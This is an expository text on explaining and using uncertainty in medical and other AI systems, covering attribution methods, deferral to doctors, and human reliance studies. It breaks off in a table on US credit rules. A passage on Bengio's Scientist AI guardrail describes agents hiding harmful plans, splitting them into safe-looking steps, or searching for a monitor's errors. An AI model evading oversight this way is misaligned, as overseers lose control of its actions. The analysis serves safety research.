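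*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening model that wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. The prediction's uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw the scores said that a yes-or-no entry wasn't enough and that the model needed data on how much he smoked.

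An ordinary attribution can miss the source of the uncertainty. For the 31-year-old woman with dangerously low oxygen, it would list only her age. But an uncertainty attribution can only divide up uncertainty that the system has detected, and the original triage model is 97% confident about her, so there is almost none to divide. The examples below therefore use the four-model ensemble, in which two models follow the age rule and two follow the blood oxygen rule.

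### Dividing entropy among the features

Shapley values can divide any quantity that depends on a set of features, including the entropy of a prediction. InfoSHAP, which Watson and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this. In the form given by Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, the value of a set of features S for a patient x is

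v(S, x) = E[H(Y | x_S, X_rest)]

where H is the entropy of the predicted outcome Y, x_S are the patient's values for the features in S, and X_rest are values for the remaining features, drawn from other patients.

If the model separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, the same method can divide either part. Suppose the four models agree about every recorded patient, 6% of patients are under 40, and 10% have a saturation below 88%. The woman's epistemic uncertainty is then:

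| Features known | Average uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Age | 0.10 |
| Oxygen | 0.06 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Averaging over the two possible orders gives age a score of 0.52 bits and oxygen 0.48. The hospital code scores zero because none of the models uses it. The doctor can now see that oxygen matters, but can't tell from two similar scores that the problem is the combination of age and oxygen.

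Koenen and colleagues extend the method to forecasts with several parts. Suppose a hospital forecasts whether each of two wards will be full tomorrow, and each has a 50% chance. If the wards fill independently, the forecast has 2 bits of entropy. If either both fill or neither does, it has 1 bit. Suppose a flu alert changes the forecast from the first case to the second. Each ward's chance stays at 50%, so the alert scores zero for each ward separately. If alerts are in force half the time, the alert scores −0.5 bits for the joint forecast on an alert day. The alert lowers the entropy even though it doubles the chance that both wards will be full, from 25% to 50%.

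In a simulation with four features and four outputs, this method identified a feature that affected only the dependence between outputs, which separate scores for each output missed. Koenen and colleagues also applied it to bicycle rentals, but nobody knows the true sources of uncertainty there, so that example shows only that the scores can be computed on real data. The scores are relative to the average case and depend on how the software replaces missing features.

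### Dividing the width of a prediction interval

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, apply Shapley values to conformal prediction intervals instead. Their value function is

v(A, x) = width of the interval for x, using only the features in A

For every set of features, developers train and calibrate a new model. Suppose the intervals for a patient's length of stay are 10 days wide with no features, 7 with oxygen level, 8 with age and 4 with both. Oxygen level then scores −3.5 days and age −2.5, so knowing the patient's oxygen level narrows the interval more than knowing their age. Developers can also attribute the upper end of the interval to features, which may matter more to a hospital planning its beds.

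An exact calculation for 12 features requires 4,096 models. Sampling random orders of the features reduces the computation, and in a test with 16 features, 1,000 orders took about a tenth as long as the exact calculation. The width of the intervals also has to vary between patients, because otherwise every patient gets the same scores.

In one simulation, five features controlled the average outcome, five controlled how much it varied, and one was noise. The scores for interval width fell between those for the average and those for the variance. This is expected because a model that lacks a feature needed to predict the average makes larger errors and needs wider intervals. As a result, a doctor who wants to know what makes a patient's stay hard to predict may get a list that partly reflects what makes the expected stay long or short. Because computing the scores involves retraining, they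 measure how useful each feature is to the training method, and the model in use might rely on different features.

Il Idrissi and colleagues also ran the method on seven real tabular datasets. On one about concrete strength, it ranked the features differently than ordinary SHAP scores did. The true sources of uncertainty aren't known, so the comparison doesn't show which ranking was better.

### Features that the model cannot reconstruct

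The method behind the lung cancer example, egRUE, needs only one network. The network compresses a patient's features into a few internal numbers and makes its prediction from those. A second component, the decoder, learns to rebuild the original features from the same numbers. It should do this well for patients like those in the training data and badly for others. The uncertainty score of feature j is

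uⱼ = |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ| × ωⱼ

where x̂ⱼ is the rebuilt value and ωⱼ is the feature's share of the total attribution for the prediction. The attribution method is a relative of integrated gradients that uses training cases as baselines. The total uncertainty is the sum of the scores.

Suppose the decoder rebuilds the woman's oxygen saturation as 95% instead of 84%, and her age as 33. These errors might be 2.2 and 0.125 standard deviations. With weights of 0.4 for oxygen and 0.6 for age, the scores are 0.88 and 0.075, which point clearly to oxygen.

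Wang and colleagues tested egRUE on two tables of cancer data and two sets of medical images. It was especially good at recognising retinal scans from another source, with an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.739 for an ensemble. Its advantage in detecting wrong predictions was smaller. On the lung cancer data, its AUROC was 0.835 and ordinary entropy's was 0.814, a difference well within the variation between runs.

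These results concern the total uncertainty, and there is less evidence for the individual scores. Five medical experts judged nine predictions about blood cells. With only an uncertainty score to guide them, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Adding the explanation tended to lower their confidence in wrong predictions with high uncertainty, but in 4 of 15 responses it raised their confidence in wrong predictions with low uncertainty.

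The weights also hide unusual values in features that the model never uses, because those features always score zero. If a model relied only on the hospital code, an unprecedented oxygen reading would score zero even if the decoder rebuilt it very badly. Developers could show the unweighted errors as well. Wang and colleagues prove that egRUE bounds the prediction error, but their proof assumes that the network's layers are invertible, and layers that discard information by compressing the input aren't invertible.

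### Changes that would make the model confident

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would alter the result. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, look for a change that would make the model confident. Their method, CLUE, uses a generative model, which learns to produce realistic inputs from a short code z. CLUE searches for the code that minimises

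H(y | x(z)) + d(x(z), x₀)

where x(z) is the input generated from z, H is the model's uncertainty about it, and d is its distance from the original input x₀.

For the woman of 31, CLUE might raise her saturation from 84% to 94%, which would make all four models choose "home". A saturation of 88% would also make them agree, but every young patient in the records was above 93%, so a higher value should be more likely under the generative model. CLUE might instead raise her age to 50, which would make all four choose intensive care. These two explanations change different features and lead to opposite decisions. *δ-CLUE* (2021) therefore returns a varied set of changes within a chosen distance δ of the original code. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a way to summarise the changes for auditing a model.

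Antorán and colleagues report that CLUE outperformed simple baselines, and that people could predict a model's behaviour better after seeing CLUE's explanations. But CLUE's generative model has to represent the uncertain input well, which is hardest when the input is unlike the training data. For this reason, Wang and colleagues avoid generative models and prefer scores that refer to the patient's actual data.

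### Testing uncertainty attributions

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated another method, which Bley and colleagues introduced in 2025. The method computes an ordinary attribution for each model in an ensemble and uses the variance of each feature's scores across the models as that feature's uncertainty score. If four models give oxygen attribution scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0, its uncertainty score is 0.16. If all four give the hospital code 0.1, its uncertainty score is zero.

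Variances alone can be misleading when features are correlated. Suppose one model relies on a finger sensor for blood oxygen and another on an ear sensor, and their predictions always agree. Each sensor's score varies between the models, so both appear to cause uncertainty although there is none. The full method includes covariances between features, which would cancel the variances in this case, but Schiller and colleagues used only the variances.

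They combined this method with several kinds of attribution and used eight metrics to evaluate the results on two datasets, one of wine measurements and one of handwritten digit images. The table shows five of the metrics for the wine dataset, using an ensemble generated by Monte Carlo dropout.

| Metric | Better | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
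| Repeatability, cosine similarity | Higher | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability, rank correlation | Higher | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Uncertainty after removing top features | Lower | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Sensitivity to small input changes | Lower | 24.1 | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Rise in rank of a corrupted feature | Higher | 0.715 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |

SHAP did best on sensitivity to small input changes, but its feature rankings were almost unrelated from one run to the next. Cosine similarity makes its repeatability look excellent, probably because variances are never negative, so two lists of similar-sized scores can be close even if their order is random. The version of SHAP tested relies on random sampling, as LIME does, which adds variance unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

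Of the other three metrics, one measures how concentrated the scores are and two measure how well they match a mathematical approximation. The comparison with the approximation and the test with corrupted features are both meant to show whether uncertainty is attributed to the right features, but their results were almost uncorrelated. On the digits, corrupted patches fell in the ranking for every method. Removing features is also a doubtful test, because the replacement values can create an unfamiliar input and add uncertainty.

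Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough. Their results support this but don't show which of the approaches above is best, because they tested only the variance method. The evidence for dividing entropy or interval widths also comes mainly from simulations and tabular datasets with modest numbers of features.

### When the attribution itself is uncertain

Attributions can also be unreliable, particularly on unfamiliar inputs. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, divided test cases from three tabular datasets into groups with low, medium and high epistemic uncertainty. They added slight noise to each case and compared its SHAP feature rankings before and after. The rankings changed most in the high-uncertainty group.

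They then added random noise features to the data, retrained the models and measured the share of the attribution that went to the original features:

signal mass = (sum of |φᵢ| over original features) / (sum of |φᵢ| over all features)

Signal mass is the share of the total attribution score that goes to the original features rather than the noise features. If the original features score 0.3 and 0.2 and the noise features score 0.1 and 0.4, the signal mass is 50%. Cases with high epistemic uncertainty had consistently lower signal mass, so a larger share of their attribution went to the noise features.

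Mikriukov and colleagues interpret attributions that highlight noise in uncertain predictions as a loss of faithfulness, but the model may rely on noise when it has little relevant data. In that case the attributions are correct and give a useful warning. The researchers also found that removing the top features changed uncertain predictions less than confident ones. This is weak evidence that the attributions are wrong, because uncertain predictions often start closer to the average and have less room to change.

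One proposal is to either use a more thorough attribution method for uncertain cases or withhold the explanation. Withholding it for the most uncertain half of cases raised the share of stable explanations from about 81% to 99.6% for types of bean, but only from about 64% to 74% for wine. It also discarded 39% of the stable explanations for beans. For a neural network explained with LIME, withholding explanations cut the computation roughly in half.

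The main evidence comes from small tables with 7 to 16 features. An additional test on 100 pictures of tomato leaves found a perfect negative correlation between average uncertainty and average stability across noise levels. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because any two quantities would give the same result if one rose steadily with noise and the other fell steadily.

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) chooses the explanation according to the kind of uncertainty. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the system withholds the attribution and reports that it lacks relevant data. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it shows the nearest training case with a different answer, which is likely to be close to the input because cases with different answers overlap there. Otherwise, it shows an ordinary attribution.

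This would suit the triage model as long as the doctor learns why an explanation is missing. The system could withhold the attribution for "home" and show that the uncertainty comes from the woman's age and oxygen. But this fails if every model in the ensemble has learned the rule about age, because the doctor would still see an attribution that lists only her age.

### Calibration and attribution affect each other

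Calibrating a model can change its attributions even when its answers stay the same. *Calibrate to Interpret* (Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2022) compared attribution maps for image classifiers before and after temperature scaling and the more flexible Dirichlet calibration. The maps changed most for RISE and Meaningful Perturbation, two methods that hide parts of an image.

Overconfidence shrinks the differences that these methods need to measure. Suppose a model's logits for two possible answers are 10 apart, and hiding a patch reduces the gap to 5. The model's confidence falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 5 reduces the gaps to 2 and 1, so confidence falls from 88% to 73%. A method that averages probabilities over many random masks can therefore produce a different map after temperature scaling.

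For RISE and Meaningful Perturbation, calibration also tended to make the maps smoother and better at identifying pixels whose removal lowered the model's confidence. The maps from integrated gradients changed little. Developers who use methods based on hiding parts of the input should therefore calibrate the model first.

Attributions can also provide a confidence estimate. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, create variants of an input by resetting features to a baseline, and choose features with large attributions more often. For a feature with value xⱼ and attribution Aⱼ, the probability of a reset is

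Pⱼ = |Aⱼ/xⱼ| / (|A₁/x₁| + … + |A_n/x_n|)

The confidence is the share of variants that get the same answer as the original. It requires no training data, ensemble or calibration set.

Suppose the original triage model's attributions for the woman's age and oxygen are the same size, and the baseline is a 70-year-old with a saturation of 95%. The method resets her age with probability 84/115, or 73%, and her oxygen with probability 27%. The answer changes to intensive care only if her age is reset and her oxygen isn't, which happens 53% of the time. The confidence score for her case is therefore 47%, which is a much better warning than 97%.

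But that number depends on the units. If the hospital recorded her saturation as 16 points below 100, with a baseline of 5, the same calculation would give 88%. The method can also give low confidence to a correct answer that depends on one feature. If a model rightly used only blood oxygen, resetting a dangerously low value would always change its answer, so the confidence would be zero. Images suit the method better because the evidence is usually spread over many pixels. Jha and colleagues found that confidence was low on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs, where accuracy was low too. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning, but the finding doesn't show that a score of 47% means a 47% chance of being correct. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list the method as a possible confidence measure in their report on safety arguments for autonomous systems.

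### Asking a person which feature is meant

Some uncertainty arises because the training data don't determine which features a model should use. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in their 2020 paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. The researchers found such differences in image, text and medical models, including between models that differed only in their random starting point.

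An ordinary ensemble may not reveal the ambiguity, because all its members can learn the same rule. In 2022, Lee, Yao and Finn proposed a more deliberate search in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They train several predictors together to minimise

error on labelled cases + λ₁ × I + λ₂ × D

Here I is the mutual information between the predictors' answers on unlabelled cases, which is zero if knowing one predictor's answer doesn't help guess another's. D measures how far each predictor's overall mix of answers is from the expected mix, so a predictor can't differ from the others just by always giving the same answer. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term.

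For triage, one predictor might learn the rule about age and another the rule about blood oxygen. When their predictions for a patient differ, a doctor's answer about that patient eliminates the wrong rule, as in KWIK learning. Lee and colleagues tested the method on image and text problems in which a shortcut matched the intended feature in every labelled example. Giving more weight to exceptions, as in the Waterbirds experiments, can't help with these problems because the labelled data contain no exceptions.

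The method forces predictors to disagree, so their disagreement isn't a probability, and some of the alternatives may be absurd. It also depends heavily on the unlabelled data. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), Benoit, Jiang and colleagues tested this method and a related one and found that performance could fall sharply when the mix of unlabelled cases was unsuitable. Training more predictors did not solve the problem. Performance also depended on the network's design and earlier training. The triage hospitals would need unlabelled records of young patients with low oxygen, perhaps from another hospital, because without them the two rules would agree on every available patient.

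## Using confidence and attributions in deployment

Asking a doctor about a patient takes time, so a triage system needs a rule for when a question is worth its cost. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived the standard rule in 1957. Suppose that deferring a case to a person costs d and a wrong answer costs e. If the model's confidence c is accurate, answering has an expected cost of (1 − c) × e. The system should answer when this is no more than d, which means when

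c ≥ 1 − d/e

If a doctor's review costs 3 units and an error costs 20, then d/e is 0.15 and the threshold is 0.85. Of the 1,000 triage predictions used earlier to measure calibration, the model would answer only the 300 it rated 0.9. The cost of errors would average 2 units per patient if that confidence were accurate. But 20% of these answers are wrong, so the average is 4 units, more than the 3 units it would cost to defer each case to a doctor.

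Correcting the confidence separately for each hospital works even better. In the earlier breakdown, 190 of the 200 predictions from the other hospitals were right, but only 50 of the 100 from Hospital 3 were. Answering all 300 costs 1,200 units, and deferring them all costs 900. Answering the 200 from the other hospitals and deferring the 100 from Hospital 3 costs 500.

The value of d should account for the doctor's mistakes as well as the doctor's time. When some errors do more harm than others, a single threshold is not enough. Suppose sending home a patient who needs the ward has a loss of 20 units, and sending home one who needs intensive care has a loss of 200. If the model gives a patient probabilities of 90% for "home", 8% for the ward and 2% for intensive care, the "home" prediction passes the threshold of 0.85. But sending her home has an expected loss of 0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 200 =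 5.6 units, which is more than d, so the system should defer.

### How many cases to answer

Hospitals can often only guess at d and e, so developers look at the results for every possible threshold. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among the answered cases, called the risk, against the share of cases that the system answers. Researchers call that share the coverage, although it is unrelated to the coverage of prediction sets. The triage model's curve has three points:

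| Lowest confidence answered | Share of cases answered | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 29% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 32% |

The error rate would be about 32% at every level if the model's confidence were uninformative. If confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the model could answer 68% of cases without an error.

Recalibration can't improve this curve if it keeps the cases in the same order. Shen (2026) proves this for every strictly increasing correction in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. Platt scaling lowered the triage model's top confidence from 0.9 to 0.80, but the 300 most confident predictions are the same, so a system that answers 30% of cases will make the same 60 errors. Recalibration does change the meaning of the threshold. At a cut-off of 0.85, the original model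 answers 300 cases that it should defer, and the corrected model defers them.

The proof treats confidence as a single number for each case. Temperature scaling can still reorder cases when a classifier has three or more possible answers. A patient with logits of 2, 0 and −20 gets a confidence of 88%, and one with logits of 3, 0 and 0 gets 91%. A temperature of 2 changes these to 73% and 69%, reversing their order, because the second patient has two close alternatives instead of one. Corrections that differ between groups can also reorder cases, and the separate correction for Hospital 3 reduced the cost by doing so.

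Shen also tested whether small language models state their confidence well enough to decide when to defer. The 11 models had between 0.5 and 14 billion weights and answered school science questions and questions that invite common misconceptions. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of the science questions right, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509, so it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and no correction that keeps the confidence scores in the same order can fix that.

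Choosing a threshold from a small sample is also risky, because the observed error rate may be low by luck. Shen therefore calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. If a model makes no errors in n test answers, the limit at 95% certainty is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

so 14 correct answers are enough to support a limit of 20%, and 29 are enough for 10%. Any errors raise the number needed, and so does trying several thresholds on the same data. With 200 test questions for each task, only three of the 22 combinations of model and task qualified at 20%, and none did at 10%. One that qualified was Qwen2.5-14B on the misconception questions. It answered 43.6% of them with an error rate of 14.2%, compared with 21.5% when it answered everything.

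These limits assume that new questions resemble the test questions. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on the science questions to the misconception questions, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. A hospital that adds a new kind of patient would need to choose its threshold again.

### Taking the doctor's strengths into account

Chow's rule gives every deferral the same penalty, but a doctor's judgment helps more with some patients than with others. A doctor with the same information would also be guessing about the two 70-year-olds with identical readings and different outcomes, but almost any doctor would recognise that the 31-year-old woman was in danger. In learning to defer, developers use past decisions by both the model and the doctors to estimate whether the model or the doctor is more likely to be right about each case. In the simplest version,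 the system defers when the doctor's estimated chance of being right exceeds the model's by enough to justify the doctor's time. Some methods train the model together with the deferral rule, so that the model can specialise in the cases that doctors find difficult.

Doctors and models have different strengths. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for assessing liver scarring in which radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Choosing between them case by case reduced the number of assessments radiologists had to make by between 73.7% and 92.0%.

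Learned deferral can still miss unfamiliar patients if the model is confidently wrong about them. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added an estimate of the model's uncertainty to the deferral decision. For fluid around the lungs, this method deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for learning to defer without the estimate. Both methods had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of sick patients a system finds with the share of its positive diagnoses that are correct.

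The best-known clinical system of this kind is CoDoC, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2023. It learns from a hospital's past cases which of the AI's confidence scores to accept and which cases to defer to doctors. From each past case it uses the AI's confidence score, the doctors' opinion and the correct diagnosis, but not the medical image. On records from UK breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each image, it reduced false alarms by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66%, with the same rate of missed cancers. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5 to 15% with three of five commercial AI systems. With the other two, no deferral rule based on their confidence scores could have made a significant difference.

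In 2025, Verboom and colleagues tested a simpler rule on Dutch breast screening. Their AI model estimates the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate is. According to Healthcare in Europe, the model classifies a mammogram as normal or recalls the woman for tests only if it is certain enough. Two radiologists read the rest. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that the data covered 41,469 mammograms from 15,522 women, including 332 cancers found at screening. Radiologists would have read 61.9% of the mammograms, and the rates of recall and cancer detection would have been similar to those of ordinary double reading. With the best uncertainty score, the AI would have missed one cancer that the radiologists had found.

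Both results come from applying a rule to old records, so they don't show how radiologists would behave if they received only the cases that were difficult for an AI. Verboom hopes some women can eventually go home without a radiologist seeing their mammogram, but told RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, that this is not yet possible.

The most accurate model is not necessarily the best at deferring to a specialist. The Decoder reports a 2026 test of leading AI models on 200 radiology cases. Gemini 3.0 Pro was nearly as accurate as human experts, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand over.

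Hospitals can also learn from the cases they defer. At a webinar that Frueh describes, Thomas Dietterich, a member of the National Academies committee, called for an "outer loop" that detects unfamiliar cases, and for processes to collect more data, then retrain and retest the model. If the triage hospitals only asked a doctor about the woman and never added her record to the training data, the model would be no better prepared for the next patient like her.

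### What people do with confidence and explanations

Most hospitals would show the model's output to a doctor instead of letting the system decide who handles each case. That works only if the doctor can tell when to disagree with the model. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, studied this with 72 online workers, who saw eight facts about a person and guessed whether that person earned over $50,000. Each worker practised on 20 cases and then judged 40, with a bonus for correct answers. Working alone, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI.

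Seeing the AI's confidence made people follow it more often when its confidence was above 80%. Without that information, they followed it about equally often at every confidence level. But showing confidence did not significantly improve their final accuracy. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so rejecting its least confident answers did not help. A doctor who can examine the patient has more to add, because the examination can provide information the AI lacks.

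Zhang and colleagues also tested feature attributions, computed as Shapley values and shown as bars. The bars improved neither accuracy nor people's ability to tell when to trust the AI. However, only nine people saw them, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of describing an AI's reliability. They divided 272 people into five groups of roughly 50 and gave each person 40 income predictions to make. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases. One group saw how accurate the AI was on similar cases. To calculate this, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the AI would make mistakes, and treated each branch as a group of similar cases.

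| Help received | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence in that case | 82.5% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy therefore had little effect, while telling them its accuracy on similar cases added 3.5 percentage points. Showing its confidence in each case worked about as well.

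Both kinds of information also made people more likely to follow the AI's high-confidence errors. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that its confidence was appropriately low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. People who saw the AI's confidence had about 40% lower odds of following the low-confidence errors than people who saw only its answer, but 2.8 times the odds of following the high-confidence ones. For people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases, the odds were 45% lower and 1.9 times higher, respectively. The difference between the two formats was not statistically significant.

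*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), in which some of the same researchers apply this study to doctors, describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The figures support a weaker claim, because showing this accuracy may have misled people less than a confidence score did but still misled them more than the AI's answer alone. This is a serious problem for the 31-year-old woman, because a doctor who sees "home, 97%" may be less likely to question the answer than one who sees only "home".

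Written explanations can also make people too trusting. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared kinds of AI support on reasoning puzzles. People who saw the AI's probabilities corrected 37.5% of its wrong answers, while those who saw explanations from a language model corrected 16.2%. The second group also accepted more of the AI's correct answers, 84.2% compared with 75.8%. Accuracy rose from 24.6% without AI to between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, but there was no statistical evidence that probabilities or explanations improved accuracy more than the AI's answer alone.

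*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often than its prediction alone did, but no style of explanation significantly changed their accuracy. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from scans. Seeing an AI's estimates reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not significant, and some sonographers did worse with the explanations.

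Language models write fluent explanations whether or not their answers are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o were to be correct. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the estimates of people who read the models' usual explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting errors.

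Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording of the explanations, using openings such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When they selected responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, because most of them knew too little about the subjects to improve on a doubtful answer. The models are old, but the experiment shows that words can convey confidence without a number.

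### When people and AI do better together

Individual experiments vary so much that it helps to average across many of them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

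Combining people with the AI gave better results than either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design, people classified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. At recognising fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

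Newer experiments with generative AI show the same overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

This time, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. This is some evidence for explanations, but the analysis was exploratory, and the experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways. People can also improve by following an AI that outperforms them more often, without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

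Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results in both comparisons. This finding also comes from the exploratory analysis, but it fits the results from breast screening. For the triage hospitals, sending selected patients to a doctor may work better than showing every doctor a confidence score and a list of attributions. The doctor could also decide before seeing the model's answer, so that a confident mistake by the model wouldn't influence the decision.

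### Blocking actions that might cause harm

A confidence threshold can also control what an AI agent does. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose having a separate predictor check each action before an agent takes it. The predictor estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and the system blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. They call the predictor a Scientist AI because it is meant to explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop it.

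The predictor should consider many theories of how the world works and weight each by how well it explains the data:

P(harm) = the sum, over all theories, of P(theory given the data) × P(harm under that theory)

Suppose a triage agent proposes to discharge the 31-year-old woman, and the predictor weighs two theories, that young patients recover at home and that low oxygen is dangerous at any age. If it gives the second theory a weight of only 2%, and that theory implies a 90% chance of harm, the total probability of harm is 1.8%. A threshold of 1% would block the discharge. An ordinary classifier would choose "home" because the first theory is much more probable.

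The threshold follows from the same reasoning as Chow's rule. If allowing a harmful action is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the system should block any action with more than a 1% chance of harm.

The strongest reason to separate the predictor from the agent is that the agent may not report its own risks honestly. Developers train agents to achieve goals, and an agent might learn to hide harmful plans if revealing them would get them blocked. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system trained only to make accurate predictions has no incentive to hide risks. They also expect its probabilities to become more accurate with more computation, so better hardware would make the guardrail safer. Developers could also add a predictor to an existing agent without solving the problem of giving that agent the right goals.

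However, the probabilities of harm have to be accurate even when they are very small, and small probabilities are hard to check. If 3,000 approved actions cause no harm, the true rate could still be about 0.1%. No such record can exist for a disaster that must never happen. The predictor would have to rely on theories learned from other events, and it could miss the danger if none of those theories included it.

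The predictor also has to assess whole plans, as well as single actions, because small risks add up. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is 63%. An agent could also split a harmful plan into steps that look safe separately. So far, agents' own forecasts for whole runs have been poorly calibrated.

An agent that keeps proposing alternatives is more likely to get a harmful plan approved. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans. If the agent tries 200 different harmful plans and the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets through. A capable agent might also search deliberately for the predictor's mistakes, so the predictor needs to understand the agent's plans at least as well as the agent does. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio,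 Cohen and colleagues consider a more cautious rule, which judges an action by a plausible but pessimistic theory instead of by the average across theories. This reduces the risk of approving a harmful action but blocks more safe ones.

Blocking actions can also cause harm. If a triage agent is blocked from both discharging and admitting a patient, the patient is left waiting. Someone has to specify a safe default, such as calling a doctor, and decide what counts as harm. The separation between prediction and action may also break down, because a developer could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out that action. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and does not test a complete system. The design is worth trying as one layer of protection, but its output shouldn't be treated as a true probability of harm until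 researchers have tested it against agents that try to get past it.

### Abstention as a way to refuse people

Operators can misuse a system's ability to decline. A lender that wanted to avoid customers from one neighbourhood could train its model to report low confidence for them, then reject or delay their applications, giving the model's uncertainty as the reason. In *Confidential Guardian* (2025), Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues show that such training can lower confidence for a chosen group while leaving the model's answers accurate.

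To detect this mismatch, they propose that an auditor run the model on a reference dataset and compare its confidence with its accuracy. If the model is right about 95% of applicants from the neighbourhood but reports 60% confidence, the gap of 35 percentage points is a warning sign. The lender can then use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to prove that the reported confidence came from the model it actually uses, without revealing the model. The check works only if the reference data include enough of the people affected. Low confidence could also be an honest mistake, so the gap is a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination.

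### Legal duties to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have long required US lenders to give applicants the specific principal reasons for refusing credit or tell them how to request those reasons. A vague statement, such as that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, is not enough. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually used, with no exception for complicated models.

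The commentary even describes how to choose the reasons from a scoring system. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or with the average among all applicants. These are the baselines of an attribution method, and they can give different answers:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just qualified | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
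| Income | 20 | 35 | 24 |
| Job history | 10 | 18 | 17 |

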